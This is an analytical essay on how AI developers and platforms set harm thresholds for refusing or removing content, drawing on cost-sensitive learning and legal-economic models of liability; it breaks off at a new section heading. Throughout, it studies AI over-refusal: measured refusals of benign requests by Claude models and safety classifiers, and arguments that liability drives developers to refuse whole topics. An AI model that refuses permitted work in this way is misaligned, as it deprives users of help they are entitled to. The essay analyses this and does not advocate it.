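# How the costs a firm bears from AI harms and from over-blocking shape its safety thresholds

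## Safety thresholds, the two kinds of error and who pays for each

A safety threshold is the estimated probability of harm above which an AI model or a content platform blocks a request or a post. Firms that run chatbots, social networks and advertising systems need one because they can seldom be certain whether an item will lead to harm. A question about a toxin may come from a nurse or a poisoner, and an advertisement for an investment fund may be honest or fraudulent. A strict threshold is low, so it blocks items on slight suspicion, while a lax threshold is high. Whatever threshold a firm chooses, it will make some mistakes. Over-blocking (a false positive) means blocking, refusing or removing something harmless, and is usually called over-refusal when an AI model declines a harmless request. Under-blocking (a false negative) means letting through something harmful.

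The firm rarely bears the full cost of either kind of error. Lawsuits, fines and bad press impose some of the cost of harm on it, while much of the cost of wrongly blocking a request falls on the person who made it. If firms set thresholds according to the costs they bear, those thresholds should be too strict in some domains and too lax in others, and an outsider who knew the costs should be able to predict which.

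### How a score becomes a block

The simplest safety threshold is a cutoff score in a classifier, a program that scores each item for how likely it is to be harmful. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in the ready-made filters that Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI offer to other businesses. The filter computes a risk score for a model's answer and compares it with a preset number. If the score is at or below that number, the user sees the answer. Otherwise the user sees nothing.

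Two such filters can behave very differently. These tests used F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Microsoft's filter scored 1.000 on a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but 0.010 on one set of harmful prompts. Amazon's scored 0.922 on the same harmful set, but 0.112 on a collection of ordinary prompts. Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a competing filter, and some of the gap may come from what each vendor built its product to catch. Still, it is easy to build a filter that rarely blocks harmless prompts but misses almost all harmful ones, or one that catches most harmful prompts but also blocks many harmless ones.

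A developer can also turn a written policy into a classifier. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, writes a "constitution" of plain-language rules, generates artificial examples from it and trains the classifier on those. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. Someone still has to choose the cut-off for refusing. For their tests in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set it so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot use. This fixed the amount of over-blocking they would accept, and they then measured how much protection the classifier gave at that level.

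Other policies don't use a score. A flat ban on a topic works as a threshold for the whole topic. Whoever wrote the ban judged the average risk too high and chose not to assess individual requests.

Developers often block requests by training the model itself to decline, rather than by adding a separate filter. They set no numerical threshold, but the pattern of refusals shows roughly where the threshold lies. *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening for biological designs, gave three Claude models a mixture of toxin sequences and benign ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of the toxins and 38% of the benign sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76% and 7%, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none of either. Opus 4.8 refused far fewer benign sequences than Sonnet 5 but about as many toxins (the margins of error for the toxins overlap), so it is better at telling the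 two apart. A change of threshold alone could not explain this, because moving a threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. A firm that wants less over-blocking can therefore relax its threshold or pay to make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Age gates apply a threshold to a person instead of a request. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the hours of activity and the user's stated age. Accounts judged to be under 18 lose access to some content, including sexual, romantic and violent role play. Where OpenAI is unsure, it defaults to the restricted version. By August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, the system was automatically moving such users into a separate teen product. Access tiers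 work similarly. A firm that reserves a capable model for vetted customers blocks everyone else in advance, based on an estimate of who they probably are.

### Why rare harms produce many false alarms

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 950 of the harmful requests (95%) and wrongly flags 9,990 of the harmless ones (1%).

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
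|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 950 | 9,990 |
| Let through | 50 | 989,010 |

Fewer than one block in eleven is correct, even though the filter is working properly, because harmless requests are so numerous that 1% of them outnumber 95% of the harmful ones.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools that predict rare violence, gives the general formula. Write π for the base rate (the share of items that are harmful) and LR for the likelihood ratio, which is the rate at which the tool flags harmful items divided by the rate at which it flags harmless ones. Then

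share of flags that are correct = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1/LR)).

In the example, π is 0.1% and LR is 95, which gives 8.7%. The formula holds for any method of sorting, including human judgment. At a base rate of 1%, a tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least 99 for half its flags to be right. At 0.1%, it needs at least 999. To reach that ratio while still catching 95% of the harmful requests, the filter above would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1% to just under 0.1%.

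Whether a filter with ten wrong blocks for every right one is too strict depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. This filter prevents 950 harms but makes 9,990 wrong blocks, so it does more good than harm if one of the harms it prevents is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a wrong block. Help with a nerve agent surely meets that condition, but a rude joke surely doesn't.

### Who bears the cost of each error

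When something harmful gets through, the firm may owe damages or a fine, get bad press, and lose advertisers and users. OpenAI introduced its age gate while facing several of these pressures. Panzer (2026) noted in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* that the company faced seven lawsuits in 2025 alleging psychological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors, and that state lawmakers were considering tighter rules.

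*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) compares the maximum fines under two laws with the cost of the moderation those laws call for. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover, and NetzDG, Germany's law on illegal content in social networks, set a maximum of EUR 50 million. With human moderators at $20 an hour, adjusted for purchasing power, preventing 80% of users' exposure to hate speech would cost about 1.3% of global annual revenue for English and about $21 million for German. A firm that expected the maximum fine would therefore find moderation cheaper. But the firm's calculation should use the fine a regulator is likely to impose, multiplied by the chance that it imposes one at all, rather than the maximum, and that product may be tiny.

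Victims bear any losses from AI harms that the firm does not compensate. They may be users, such as a teenager whom a chatbot encourages to self-harm, or people who never used the product, such as a woman whose photograph someone else altered using it. Many will never sue, and some will never learn which service was involved.

Over-blocking harms users, who lose an answer, a post or an account, and third parties, who lose what they would have read or bought. Some of this harm also reaches the firm. The first version of Anthropic's classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, which Anthropic said frustrated users. Cunningham and colleagues write that this refusal rate and the computing cost limited how viable the system was to deploy. Anthropic then worked to bring the rate down to 0.05%. It would have had little reason to do so if over-blocking harmed only other people.

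Averages like 0.38% can hide which users bear the errors, though. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first-generation classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set of chemistry questions and 26% of a harder, specialist set. It attributes these mistakes to the classifier not being capable enough, and larger classifiers did make fewer of them at the same level of protection. Until the classifiers improve, working chemists bear a loss that barely affects the average across all traffic.

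The age gate makes both kinds of error. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI's system had taken minors for adults in roughly 12% of cases. With about 100 million underage users a week, that could mean some 12 million teenagers treated as adults, despite the system's cautious default. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in the teen version, who could get out by giving a selfie video or an official ID to Persona, an outside verification company. OpenAI had conceded in advance that asking for ID was "a privacy compromise for adults" but judged it worthwhile. That may be right, but the adults bear the loss of privacy, while the company faces the lawsuits.

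### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that an item is harmful. Let H be the harm if a harmful item gets through, and B the loss if the firm blocks a harmless one. Both count the cost to everyone, whoever pays, and correct decisions cost nothing. Letting the item through then costs pH on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p)B. Blocking is the cheaper choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which rearranges to

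p > B/(B + H).

This is the socially best threshold, which minimises the total cost of both errors. The general form comes from Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a standard reference in machine learning. When the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%. As H grows relative to B, the threshold falls towards zero, so it can be right to block an item that is very probably harmless.

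A firm sees only part of these costs. Call the fraction of a social cost that the firm itself ends up paying, through law, reputation or lost business, its internalised share. If the firm bears share a of H and share b of B, it compares p × aH with (1 − p) × bB, and it blocks when

p > bB/(bB + aH).

The firm's threshold is too strict when b is smaller than a, and too lax when b is larger than a. When the two shares are equal and above zero, they cancel, however small they are. Elkan makes the general point that multiplying all costs by the same positive number leaves every decision unchanged.

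If letting a harmful item through in some domain is 19 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, we can set H = 19 and B = 1.

| Share of harm the firm bears (a) | Share of over-blocking loss it bears (b) | Firm's threshold | Compared with the social best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | the same |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 5% | the same |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | about 1% | too strict |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | about 51% | too lax |

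The firm in the second row bears only 2% of the damage it does, but it still picks the right threshold for the classifier it has because it bears equal shares of the costs of both kinds of error. It has very little reason to pay for a better classifier, however, since it would bear all of the expense and get only 2% of the benefit. Formal models of liability therefore have to cover both the choice of threshold and the choice of classifier.

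The two failures also differ in cost per request. A request with a 3% chance of being harmful costs society 0.57 on average if it is let through and 0.97 if it is blocked, so society should let it through. The strict firm in the third row blocks it, at a net loss of 0.40. A request with a 30% chance of harm costs 5.7 if it is let through and 0.7 if it is blocked. The lax firm in the fourth row lets it through, at a net loss of 5.0, more than twelve times the strict firm's loss. Strictness can still do more damage overall, because where harm is rare there may be a great many requests at 3% for each one at 30%.

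### What an observed threshold reveals

The rule also runs backwards. If a firm blocks above some probability t, and does so because that serves it best, then its own costs must satisfy

t/(1 − t) = bB/(aH).

The left side is the firm's revealed cost ratio, which is the cost to the firm of a wrong block divided by its cost from letting a harmful item through. A threshold of 1% implies that a harmful item let through costs the firm 99 times as much as a wrong block. Meta's internal documents give a threshold of 95% for banning suspected scam advertisers, which implies that a wrong block costs the firm 19 times as much as a scam it lets through.

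The ratio combines the real stakes (B and H) with the firm's shares of them (a and b). A threshold of 95% is socially best if a wrong block is 19 times as bad as the harm. If the harm is instead 19 times as bad as a wrong block, the same threshold means that the firm's share of the over-blocking cost is 361 times its share of the harm. Nobody can distinguish these cases from the threshold alone, so an outsider needs a separate estimate of the stakes. Most disputes about whether a firm is too cautious or too lax will be about that estimate.

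There can be a legitimate reason for a high threshold. *Vandalism Detection in Wikipedia* (2010) assumed that, in any practical use, wrongly treating a good edit as vandalism would cost more than missing a bad one, presumably because other editors can undo a missed bad edit, while a rebuffed contributor may leave. If the first error costs 30 times as much as the second, the rule gives a threshold of about 97%. For ratios above 30, the best threshold the study found in practice was 100%, where the filter no longer separated good edits from bad.

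Published error rates are a poor guide to a firm's safety threshold. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* says that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. These figures are averages across all removed items, while the threshold is the lowest probability of a violation at which Meta removes an item, which could be almost any value below those averages. The figures also leave out harmful posts that stayed up. Meta says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, but with hundreds of billions of posts in a quarter, that could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes.

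The company computes these rates from samples that its own reviewers label. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), all at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that almost nothing outside the audit checks such a figure, and they propose a test. Each successful appeal is a removal that the platform itself reversed, so the number of successful appeals is a minimum for the number of wrong removals. If that minimum exceeds the platform's declared error budget, the platform missed its target. The paper is theoretical and does not apply the test to data. The test can show that a platform missed its target but not that it met it, because wrong removals that users never appeal are not counted.

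We can't infer t from Anthropic's 0.1% budget either, because the budget fixes how many conversations the classifier may refuse. The implied threshold is the probability of harm in the last conversation that fits within the budget. If there were more attackers, that probability would change under the same budget.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule needs calibrated scores, meaning that, for example, about 5% of the items that score 5% should turn out to be harmful. *To do or not to do* (2021) stresses that scores that only rank items from safer to riskier are not enough. Many classifiers produce only such scores. Elkan notes that one common type puts items in roughly the right order but pushes its probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommends finding the cut-off by trying different values on real data.

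A classifier's scores can also overstate the probability of harm, because developers often train it on a mixture with far more harmful examples than real traffic contains. Suppose half the training examples were harmful, and the classifier gives a request a score of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. If one request in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, Elkan's correction for a changed base rate divides those odds by 999, and the true probability is about 1.9%. If the socially best threshold is 5%, the firm should let that request through. A "95% threshold" may therefore be strict or lax, depending on what the 95% measures.

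Setting the threshold also requires knowing B and H. Damages awards and fines roughly indicate the size of some harms, but no similar figure exists for a question that went unanswered. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (2025), a mathematical model of the trade-off between removing harmful material and preserving speech, measures speech by the fraction of content still on the platform. This measure is convenient, but it gives a deleted joke the same weight as a deleted warning about a faulty drug.

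Costs also differ from item to item, so a single threshold is wrong for most items. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives each item its own threshold. In Elkan's example, a bank is liable for fraud, so approving a fraudulent card payment costs it the whole amount. Refusing an honest payment costs it $20 in customer annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, and approving an honest one earns 2% of the payment. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. The bank is unusual among firms because the law makes it pay for nearly all the harm it lets through.

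Finally, the rule allows only two actions, but real systems have more. Anthropic's newer design sends suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier instead of refusing them. Cunningham and colleagues tested one version that sent about 10% of traffic to this second stage. Because the first stage refuses nobody, its threshold for flagging an exchange can be very low. A firm can also send flagged exchanges to human reviewers or ask users for proof of age.

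Adding review as a third action changes the best thresholds a lot. If B is still 1 and H is still 19, and a reviewer who is always right costs 0.1 per item, review is cheaper than letting an item through once p passes about 0.5%, and cheaper than blocking it until p reaches 90%. The threshold for automatic blocking therefore rises from 5% to 90%, even though the costs of the two errors haven't changed. So a firm with a very high blocking threshold may be behaving well, provided it actually reviews the items between the two thresholds.

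A fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, has the opposite effect. It reduces B because the user still gets an answer. If the weaker answer is worth three quarters as much as the stronger one, B drops from 1 to 0.25 and the best threshold falls from 5% to about 1.3%. A firm with a fallback should therefore step in more often than a firm that can only refuse, as long as the weaker model is of no real use to an attacker.

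## Economic models of how liability and competition move the threshold

A firm sets its safety threshold too strictly or too loosely when it bears a different share of the harm it lets through than of the loss from over-blocking. In economic models, these shares depend on who can make the firm pay, what it earns from each item, and where its users could go instead. Most of these models concern platforms that host other people's posts, advertisements or goods, so they need some adapting to apply to chatbots.

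The economic model closest to the threshold rule is by James Grimmelmann, a law professor, and Pengfei Zhang, an economist. In their article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *From the DMCA to the DSA* (2023), they work out what a profit-seeking platform would remove under each of the main liability rules.

### What a post is worth, and to whom

In the model, hosting a post earns the platform revenue p and brings society a benefit s. If the post is harmful, it also does harm h to someone else. The platform cannot tell which posts are harmful, but it knows the probability λ that each one is. (The threshold rule used p for this probability.) Removing a post reduces its revenue, benefit and harm to zero.

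Grimmelmann and Zhang assume that the benefit of content to society, s, is always larger than its benefit to the platform, p. For example, a plumbing tutorial benefits its creator, the viewers who remember it, and the people they tell about it, but the platform collects only the advertising revenue.

Unlike in the simple threshold rule, a harmful post here also brings the benefit s, so hosting a post is worth s − λh on average. Society should want it hosted as long as λ is below s/h. The two rules agree if H is the net harm of letting a harmful item through, because substituting B = s and H = h − s into B/(B + H) gives s/h.

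Suppose a post brings society a benefit of 20, earns the platform 5, and does harm of 100 if it is harmful. The socially best threshold is then to remove posts that are more than 20% likely to be harmful. Under immunity, where nobody can sue the platform, it hosts anything that earns money, even a post that is 90% likely to be harmful, because the harm costs it nothing.

Immunity can also lead a platform to remove too much. Some harmless posts lose the platform money, perhaps because advertisers dislike appearing next to them. The platform removes these posts even if they are worth 20 to everyone else. Whether it is too lax or too strict overall depends on whether it ignores more harm to victims or more benefit to readers and posters. The two could cancel out, but Grimmelmann and Zhang see no particular reason to expect that.

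### Strict liability and collateral censorship

Strict liability makes the platform pay for all the harm its posts cause, however careful it was. This usually works well for factories, because a factory that pays for injuries takes the precautions that are worth their cost. But the platform in the example hosts a post only if its revenue of 5 exceeds the expected damages of λ × 100, so its threshold drops to 5%. It therefore removes every post with a risk between 5% and 20%, even though society would rather keep them.

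This happens whenever p is smaller than s. The platform bears all the harm but captures only part of the benefit, so it stops hosting too early. The proof requires that posts have benefits the platform does not capture and that the platform is unsure which posts are harmful. If it could tell for certain at no cost, it would delete the harmful ones. Grimmelmann and Zhang at one point call strict liability efficient in that case, but they show elsewhere that the platform would still drop harmless posts that lose money, as it does under immunity.

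The model expresses in equations an argument by Felix Wu, also a law professor, about collateral censorship, the removal of lawful speech by an intermediary that fears liability for what others say. In *Collateral Censorship and the Limits of Intermediary Immunity*, Wu (2011) first considers the objection that intermediaries should not be immune if speakers are not. All liability for speech discourages people from speaking, yet hardly anyone thinks speakers should be immune, so a message board's immunity for what its users post needs a separate justification.

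Wu argues that the board would suppress more than the speaker would. People write reviews and comments to build a reputation, take revenge, repay a community or express themselves, and the board gets none of these benefits. Its advertising revenue depends on having many posts but barely on any particular one. The board also faces more legal risk, because it must judge many posts with little time for each, while a speaker may have seen the events and kept the documents. A financial message board that was liable for its users' posts might therefore remove every accusation of corporate wrongdoing, including true whistleblowing, which would be among the riskiest posts to keep.

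In principle the speaker could pay the board to take the risk, but Wu thinks this would rarely work, because bargaining over each post costs too much and a speaker willing to risk a lawsuit may not have the cash to cover the board's risk as well. Others have argued that a board that deletes too much will lose customers. Wu accepts that this may discourage excessive deletion, but doubts it is enough when users have few alternatives and cannot see what has been deleted.

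Wu also sets limits on the argument. It does not justify protecting a blogger who repeats a rumour, because the blogger has a speaker's motives. It also does not justify protecting an internet provider that promised to scan a customer's email for viruses and didn't, since only the provider could have made or kept that promise.

### When checking costs money

Grimmelmann and Zhang also let the platform pay c to learn for certain whether a post is harmful, and then remove it if it is. Checking a post is worth (1 − λ)s − c to society. When λ lies between c/(h − s) and 1 − c/s, this is better than either leaving the post up or removing it without checking. A platform under strict liability makes the same comparison with p in place of s.

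| Cost of checking a post | Society would check posts with a risk of | Platform under strict liability would check posts with a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5% to 90% | 2.1% to 60% |
| 4 | 5% to 80% | 4.2% to 20% |
| 5 | 6.25% to 75% | none |

When checking a post costs 2, the platform deletes posts with a risk between 60% and 90% without checking them, although checking would be better for society. When checking costs 5, which is all the platform earns from a post, it checks nothing and deletes every post with a risk above 5%. The incentive to sort good posts from bad depends on how much the firm earns from a good one. A service that earns a fraction of a cent per item will hardly ever pay a person to review an item, however valuable it is to its author.

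### Rules between immunity and full liability

Under a negligence rule, the platform pays for harm only from posts riskier than a standard set by a court or regulator. If checking were impossible and the standard were 20%, the platform in the example would make the right choice on every post. It would host everything below 20% because it could not be sued, and remove everything above because expected damages of more than 20 exceed its revenue of 5. When checking is possible, the regulator can set the standard at the risk level where checking should begin, but the platform still stops checking at too low a risk level and deletes posts that society would want it to check. The regulator also has to know s, h, λ and c. A standard set much too low has nearly the same effect as strict liability, and one set much too high has nearly the same effect as immunity.

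Under conditional immunity, a platform owes nothing while the total harm it causes stays within a set limit, but owes damages for all of it once it exceeds that limit. A perfectly informed regulator could get the same result with this rule as with negligence. But a platform that slightly misjudges the limit faces huge damages, so a cautious one would presumably remove more content than the rule requires.

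Liability on notice makes a platform liable for an item once someone has complained about it. This seems like a good solution because victims often know more than the platform. If they complained only after checking that the item was harmful, the platform would get accurate information for free. It would remove each harmful item reported to it, since the damages would exceed the revenue, and keep the rest.

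A victim can also complain without checking. If victims complain about everything they dislike, their complaints don't help the platform identify harmful posts, but they still make it liable for every harmful post they cover. Grimmelmann and Zhang conclude that the rule can then amount to strict liability, and Wu had the same worry about companies that object to unflattering but true comments. Heavy penalties for false complaints would make complaints informative again. American copyright law penalises false notices, but courts have held that a sincere belief is a defence, however unreasonable. The European Union's Digital Services Act instead gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations that must be diligent and accurate.

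Must-carry rules prevent over-blocking by forcing a platform to host everything. This helps only if the good posts the rule keeps up outweigh the bad ones, and if the platform can still make a profit. Texas and Florida passed social media laws with a narrower rule that covers only lawful content. In the model, a platform under this narrower rule may remove harmful posts, but it has to check each one first. It will pay for the check only where a post loses it money, so harmful posts that earn money stay up.

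Two court rulings in the 1990s gave platforms a reason not to moderate at all. In 1991 a court excused the online service CompuServe from liability for content on its boards, which it did not edit. In 1995 a New York court held a competing service, Prodigy, liable for a user's post because Prodigy edited its boards. A platform could then avoid liability by removing nothing. In the model, this can be more profitable than moderating, and it leaves society much worse off than if the platform were immune. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which shields American platforms from liability for most user posts, whether or not the platforms moderate.

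### Bad actors who cannot pay

So far the threat of liability has made the platform stricter, but this effect weakens when the firm cannot pay for all the harm it does. A firm with assets of 10 that does harm of 100 can lose only 10, so it acts as if the harm were 10. In the example above, strict liability would then give a threshold of 5/10, or 50%, instead of 5%. This firm would be much too lax under the same rule that made a richer platform four times too strict. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. In *Holding Platforms Liable*, Hua and Spier (2023) credit Shavell (1986) with the first rigorous treatment of the problem: injurers with few assets take too little care and engage in risky activities too often.

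The party unable to pay damages is often the platform's customer. A fraudulent advertiser, for example, may be anonymous, abroad or bankrupt by the time a victim sues. Hua and Spier model a platform that charges firms for access to its users. Harmful firms gain more from each contact with a user than safe firms do. The platform can keep harmful firms out by raising its price, or it can pay for audits that detect some of them.

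Making the firms liable is enough if they can pay for the harm they do, and the platform then needs no liability of its own. If they can't pay, the harmful firms are willing to pay more for access than the safe ones, so a higher price would drive out the safe firms. Only audits can help in that case, and a platform with no liability has no reason to audit.

Suppose a safe advertiser gains 8 from each contact with a user and a harmful one gains 12. The probability of a harm of 100 is 2% with a safe advertiser and 20% with a harmful one. The platform charges 8, the most that a safe advertiser will pay. No advertiser can be made to pay damages.

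| Platform's liability for a harm of 100 | What the platform makes on each contact by a harmful advertiser |
|---|---|
| 0 | gains 8 |
| 80 | loses 8 |
| 100 | loses 12 |

Society loses 8 from such a contact, the expected harm of 20 minus the advertiser's gain of 12. Liability of 80 therefore gives the platform the right incentive, while full liability makes it spend too much on audits. Hua and Spier also find, more generally, that the best liability for the platform may be partial.

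That result depends on counting the bad actor's profit as a benefit to society. If we leave out the 4 that the harmful advertiser keeps after paying the platform, society's loss is 12 and full liability is exactly right. For fraud, that seems the better way to count. The model explains well why a platform tolerates bad customers, but its audits never remove a safe firm by mistake, so it cannot be used to argue that more liability would not cause over-blocking.

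### The argument over immunity

In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Kathryn Spier and the law professor Rory Van Loo (2025) argue that judges and lawmakers shielded platforms from liability based on two economic claims: that the market already makes platforms careful, and that liability would stifle them. They argue that neither claim justifies a broad shield.

The first claim is weakest for bystanders. Someone whose face appears in a faked sexual video suffers even if they don't use the site that hosts it, just as a factory's smoke harms neighbors who don't buy its products. People who don't use the site cannot punish it by leaving.

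Users are in a stronger position, since a dangerous platform may lose them. Polinsky and Shavell argued that buyers pay more for safer products, so product liability adds little, and platforms have cited them in court. Spier and Van Loo reply that this argument holds only if buyers know the risks and act on them. Platform users often know little about the risks, and some struggle to limit their use. Spier and Van Loo cite a study that attributes about 30% of social media use to self-control problems. Bad actors also bring in revenue, directly when they buy advertisements and indirectly when their posts keep people watching. Platforms now have automated tools for finding bad actors, which they lacked when Congress passed Section 230.

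Spier and Van Loo concede that too much liability would make platforms overzealous and lead them to take down some accounts by mistake. They propose setting damages at the net harm, which is the harm to victims minus the benefit to other people. In their example, content does harm of 40, benefits users by 15 and earns the platform 30. It should stay up because its total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm. The platform would remove it if damages were the full 40, which is more than it earns, but would keep it if damages were the net harm of 25.

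This discount works when everyone knows what the content does, but much less well when the platform is unsure, and that uncertainty was the source of the over-removal. The earlier posts are worth 20 to society and 5 to the platform, and do harm of 100 if harmful. The benefit to other people is 15, so damages would fall to 85, and the platform's threshold would rise only from 5% to about 6%. The discount applies only to posts that turn out to be harmful, while most of what the platform wrongly removes is harmless. Damages of 25 would give the right threshold of 20%, because they are a quarter of the harm and the platform gets a quarter of the benefit. But victims would then recover only a quarter of their losses, and the court would have to estimate the value of speech that nobody paid for.

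Uncertain enforcement already reduces expected damages, though more crudely. If only one victim in ten sues, a platform that owes 100 per harm expects to pay 10, and its threshold is 50%. Spier and Van Loo recommend punitive damages where victims seldom sue or don't know whom to blame, so that the platform takes account of all the harm.

The two sides disagree more about facts than about theory. Grimmelmann and Zhang think that immunity makes most sense where posts greatly benefit others, harmful posts are hard to recognise, and harmful content is unprofitable. They see a strong argument that many kinds of content moderation meet these conditions. Spier and Van Loo's examples are mostly cases in which harmful content is profitable. Both sides could be right about different domains. Grimmelmann and Zhang admit that their model works less well when revenue rises with risk, as it might with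 scandalous accusations. The platform might then have no single threshold, and could prefer to host the riskiest items and remove milder ones.

### Revenue, competition and the marginal user

Firms moderate to please their customers even without any threat of a lawsuit, and which customers they please depends on how they earn money. Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2022), in *Implications of Revenue Models and Technology for Content Moderation Strategies*, model a platform that loses some users when it removes extreme posts and gains others who prefer milder ones. A platform funded by advertising wants as many users as possible, so it is more likely to moderate than one funded by subscriptions, but it does so less aggressively. In this model, better moderation technology always benefits the subscription platform, which can charge users for the improvement, but doesn't always benefit the advertising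 platform, which may therefore keep a poor classifier for longer.

A platform that charges subscriptions may still provide too little safety. In 1975 the economist Michael Spence showed that a firm chooses its product's quality based on the preferences of its marginal customer, the one who is undecided about buying. Spier and Van Loo apply this to safety and conclude that a platform will provide too little if its undecided users care less about safety than its committed users do.

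The same reasoning applies to over-blocking. Suppose a chemist pays $20 a month for a chatbot that is worth $100 a month to her. If wrong refusals halve that value, she still gets $50 of value for $20, so she stays and the firm loses nothing. The firm has reason to consider her loss only if she complains loudly or puts off other customers. A customer who pays the same price but values the chatbot at $21 would leave if refusals reduced that value by more than $1. Firms can therefore be expected to respond faster to refusals that irritate casual users than to those that hurt specialists who depend on the product.

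Competition helps reduce over-blocking because customers who would otherwise put up with refusals may leave. If a rival offers the chemist nearly the same service without the refusals, she can switch, and the firm loses her $20. A firm that could lose users to a more permissive rival has a reason to relax its threshold, but competition gives it no matching reason to protect bystanders, who aren't customers and so can't leave. Where the only victims are bystanders, competition should make firms laxer, which is an improvement only if they were too strict before.

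When users are the victims, the effect of competition depends on what they can see. Hua and Spier consider two competing platforms, each with its own users, while the firms that pay for access can join both. When harmful firms will pay more for access than safe ones, competition hardly changes a platform's incentive to audit, because users expect both platforms to audit equally and divide evenly between them. When a higher price would keep harmful firms out, competition makes platforms more willing to charge it, and if the platforms are similar enough, liability becomes unnecessary.

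### From hosting posts to generating answers

Unlike a message board, an AI developer produces the words with its own system, so a court might well treat it as the speaker. The problem Wu described would remain, because Wu's test is whether a firm has a speaker's motives, and Wu criticises courts for asking instead who made up the content. A developer gains no reputation, revenge or self-expression from one answer about one politician. If it has to pay for the false answers while users get most of the value of the true ones, it has the same reason as the message board to stay silent.

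Liability on notice also works differently for chatbots than for platforms that host posts. A platform can delete a post after a complaint, but by the time someone complains that a chatbot has libelled them, the answer has already reached the user, and the next one will use different words. The developer can retrain the model, which is slow and may not work, or block the subject altogether. Complaints about single errors could therefore lead developers to make the model refuse any question about a name or topic.

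Unlike a message board, a chatbot developer can make the answers themselves less likely to be harmful. Suppose a chatbot gets questions on a topic where 10% of its answers are harmfully wrong, and the values are 20, 5 and 100 as before. Under strict liability the developer refuses the topic because expected damages of 10 exceed its revenue of 5, even though society would be better off with the answers. If better training cut the error rate to 1%, the developer could answer again and make about 4 per question, while society would gain about 19. The developer will pay for the training if it costs less than 4 per question, but not if it costs 10, even though the training would still be well worth it to society. Under immunity the developer earns about 5 either way, so it has no reason to pay for better training unless more accurate answers attract users. Liability therefore causes over-refusal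 here, but it also gives the developer its only legal incentive to reduce the error rate.

Many AI products also involve two firms, one that builds the model and another that builds an application on it. In Tsoy's 2026 model of this supply chain, competition between application builders raises investment in safety, while the model provider may invest too little. That seems plausible if customers can recognise a safer product. But Tsoy assumes that safety work never makes the product less useful. Real safety measures include refusals, and losing customers over them gives a firm a reason to do less. Because of this assumption, Tsoy's model can show underinvestment in safety but not over-refusal.

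### What the models predict

Taken together, the models link the direction of a firm's error to features of a domain that an outsider can observe.

| Feature of the domain | Expected effect on the threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Victims can trace the harm to the firm | Stricter | More of the harm returns as damages or bad press |
| The victim is a known person or company with the means to sue | Stricter | A claim or complaint is more likely |
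| The harmful items themselves earn revenue | Laxer | Blocking them costs the firm money |
| A single harmless item earns the firm very little | Stricter, if the firm is liable for harm | The firm gives up little by blocking it and won't pay to check it |
| Users who are wrongly blocked can easily leave | Laxer | The firm loses their custom |
| Users can see the danger to themselves and leave | Stricter | The firm loses their custom |
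| The possible harm exceeds everything the firm owns | Laxer | The firm cannot lose more than it has |

These predictions cover only the direction in which a threshold moves, so a firm that becomes stricter after a lawsuit may be moving towards the socially best threshold or past it. The cleanest tests would be cases where one feature changes and most others stay fixed, as when a new law makes a firm liable for something it already hosted. Comparing domains within one firm is also useful, because the firm has the same assets and much the same technology in each.

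The models predict that platforms will be lax about scam advertising, because the victims are scattered, many never learn which advertisement led to their loss, and the scammer pays the platform. They predict that chatbot developers will be strict about answers on named living people, because the victim can save a copy of a false answer and sue, and the developer earns almost nothing from any single reply. If platforms blocked scam advertisers on slight suspicion while chatbots freely repeated rumours about private citizens, that would be strong evidence against the models.

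Catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, could cause damage that exceeds any firm's assets and might be impossible to trace, so liability alone would lead firms to set a lax threshold. If developers are in fact very strict about such misuse, the main reason must be regulation, reputation or their own views about the danger, rather than fear of being sued.

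## What platforms removed when the law made them liable for hosting

The models predict that a host will remove lawful material on weak evidence if victims can sue it for leaving material up but users have no real remedy when it takes material down. Several laws create roughly these incentives. The simplest way to test the prediction is to send hosts plainly wrong complaints and count how many remove the material.

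### Hosts that obeyed baseless complaints

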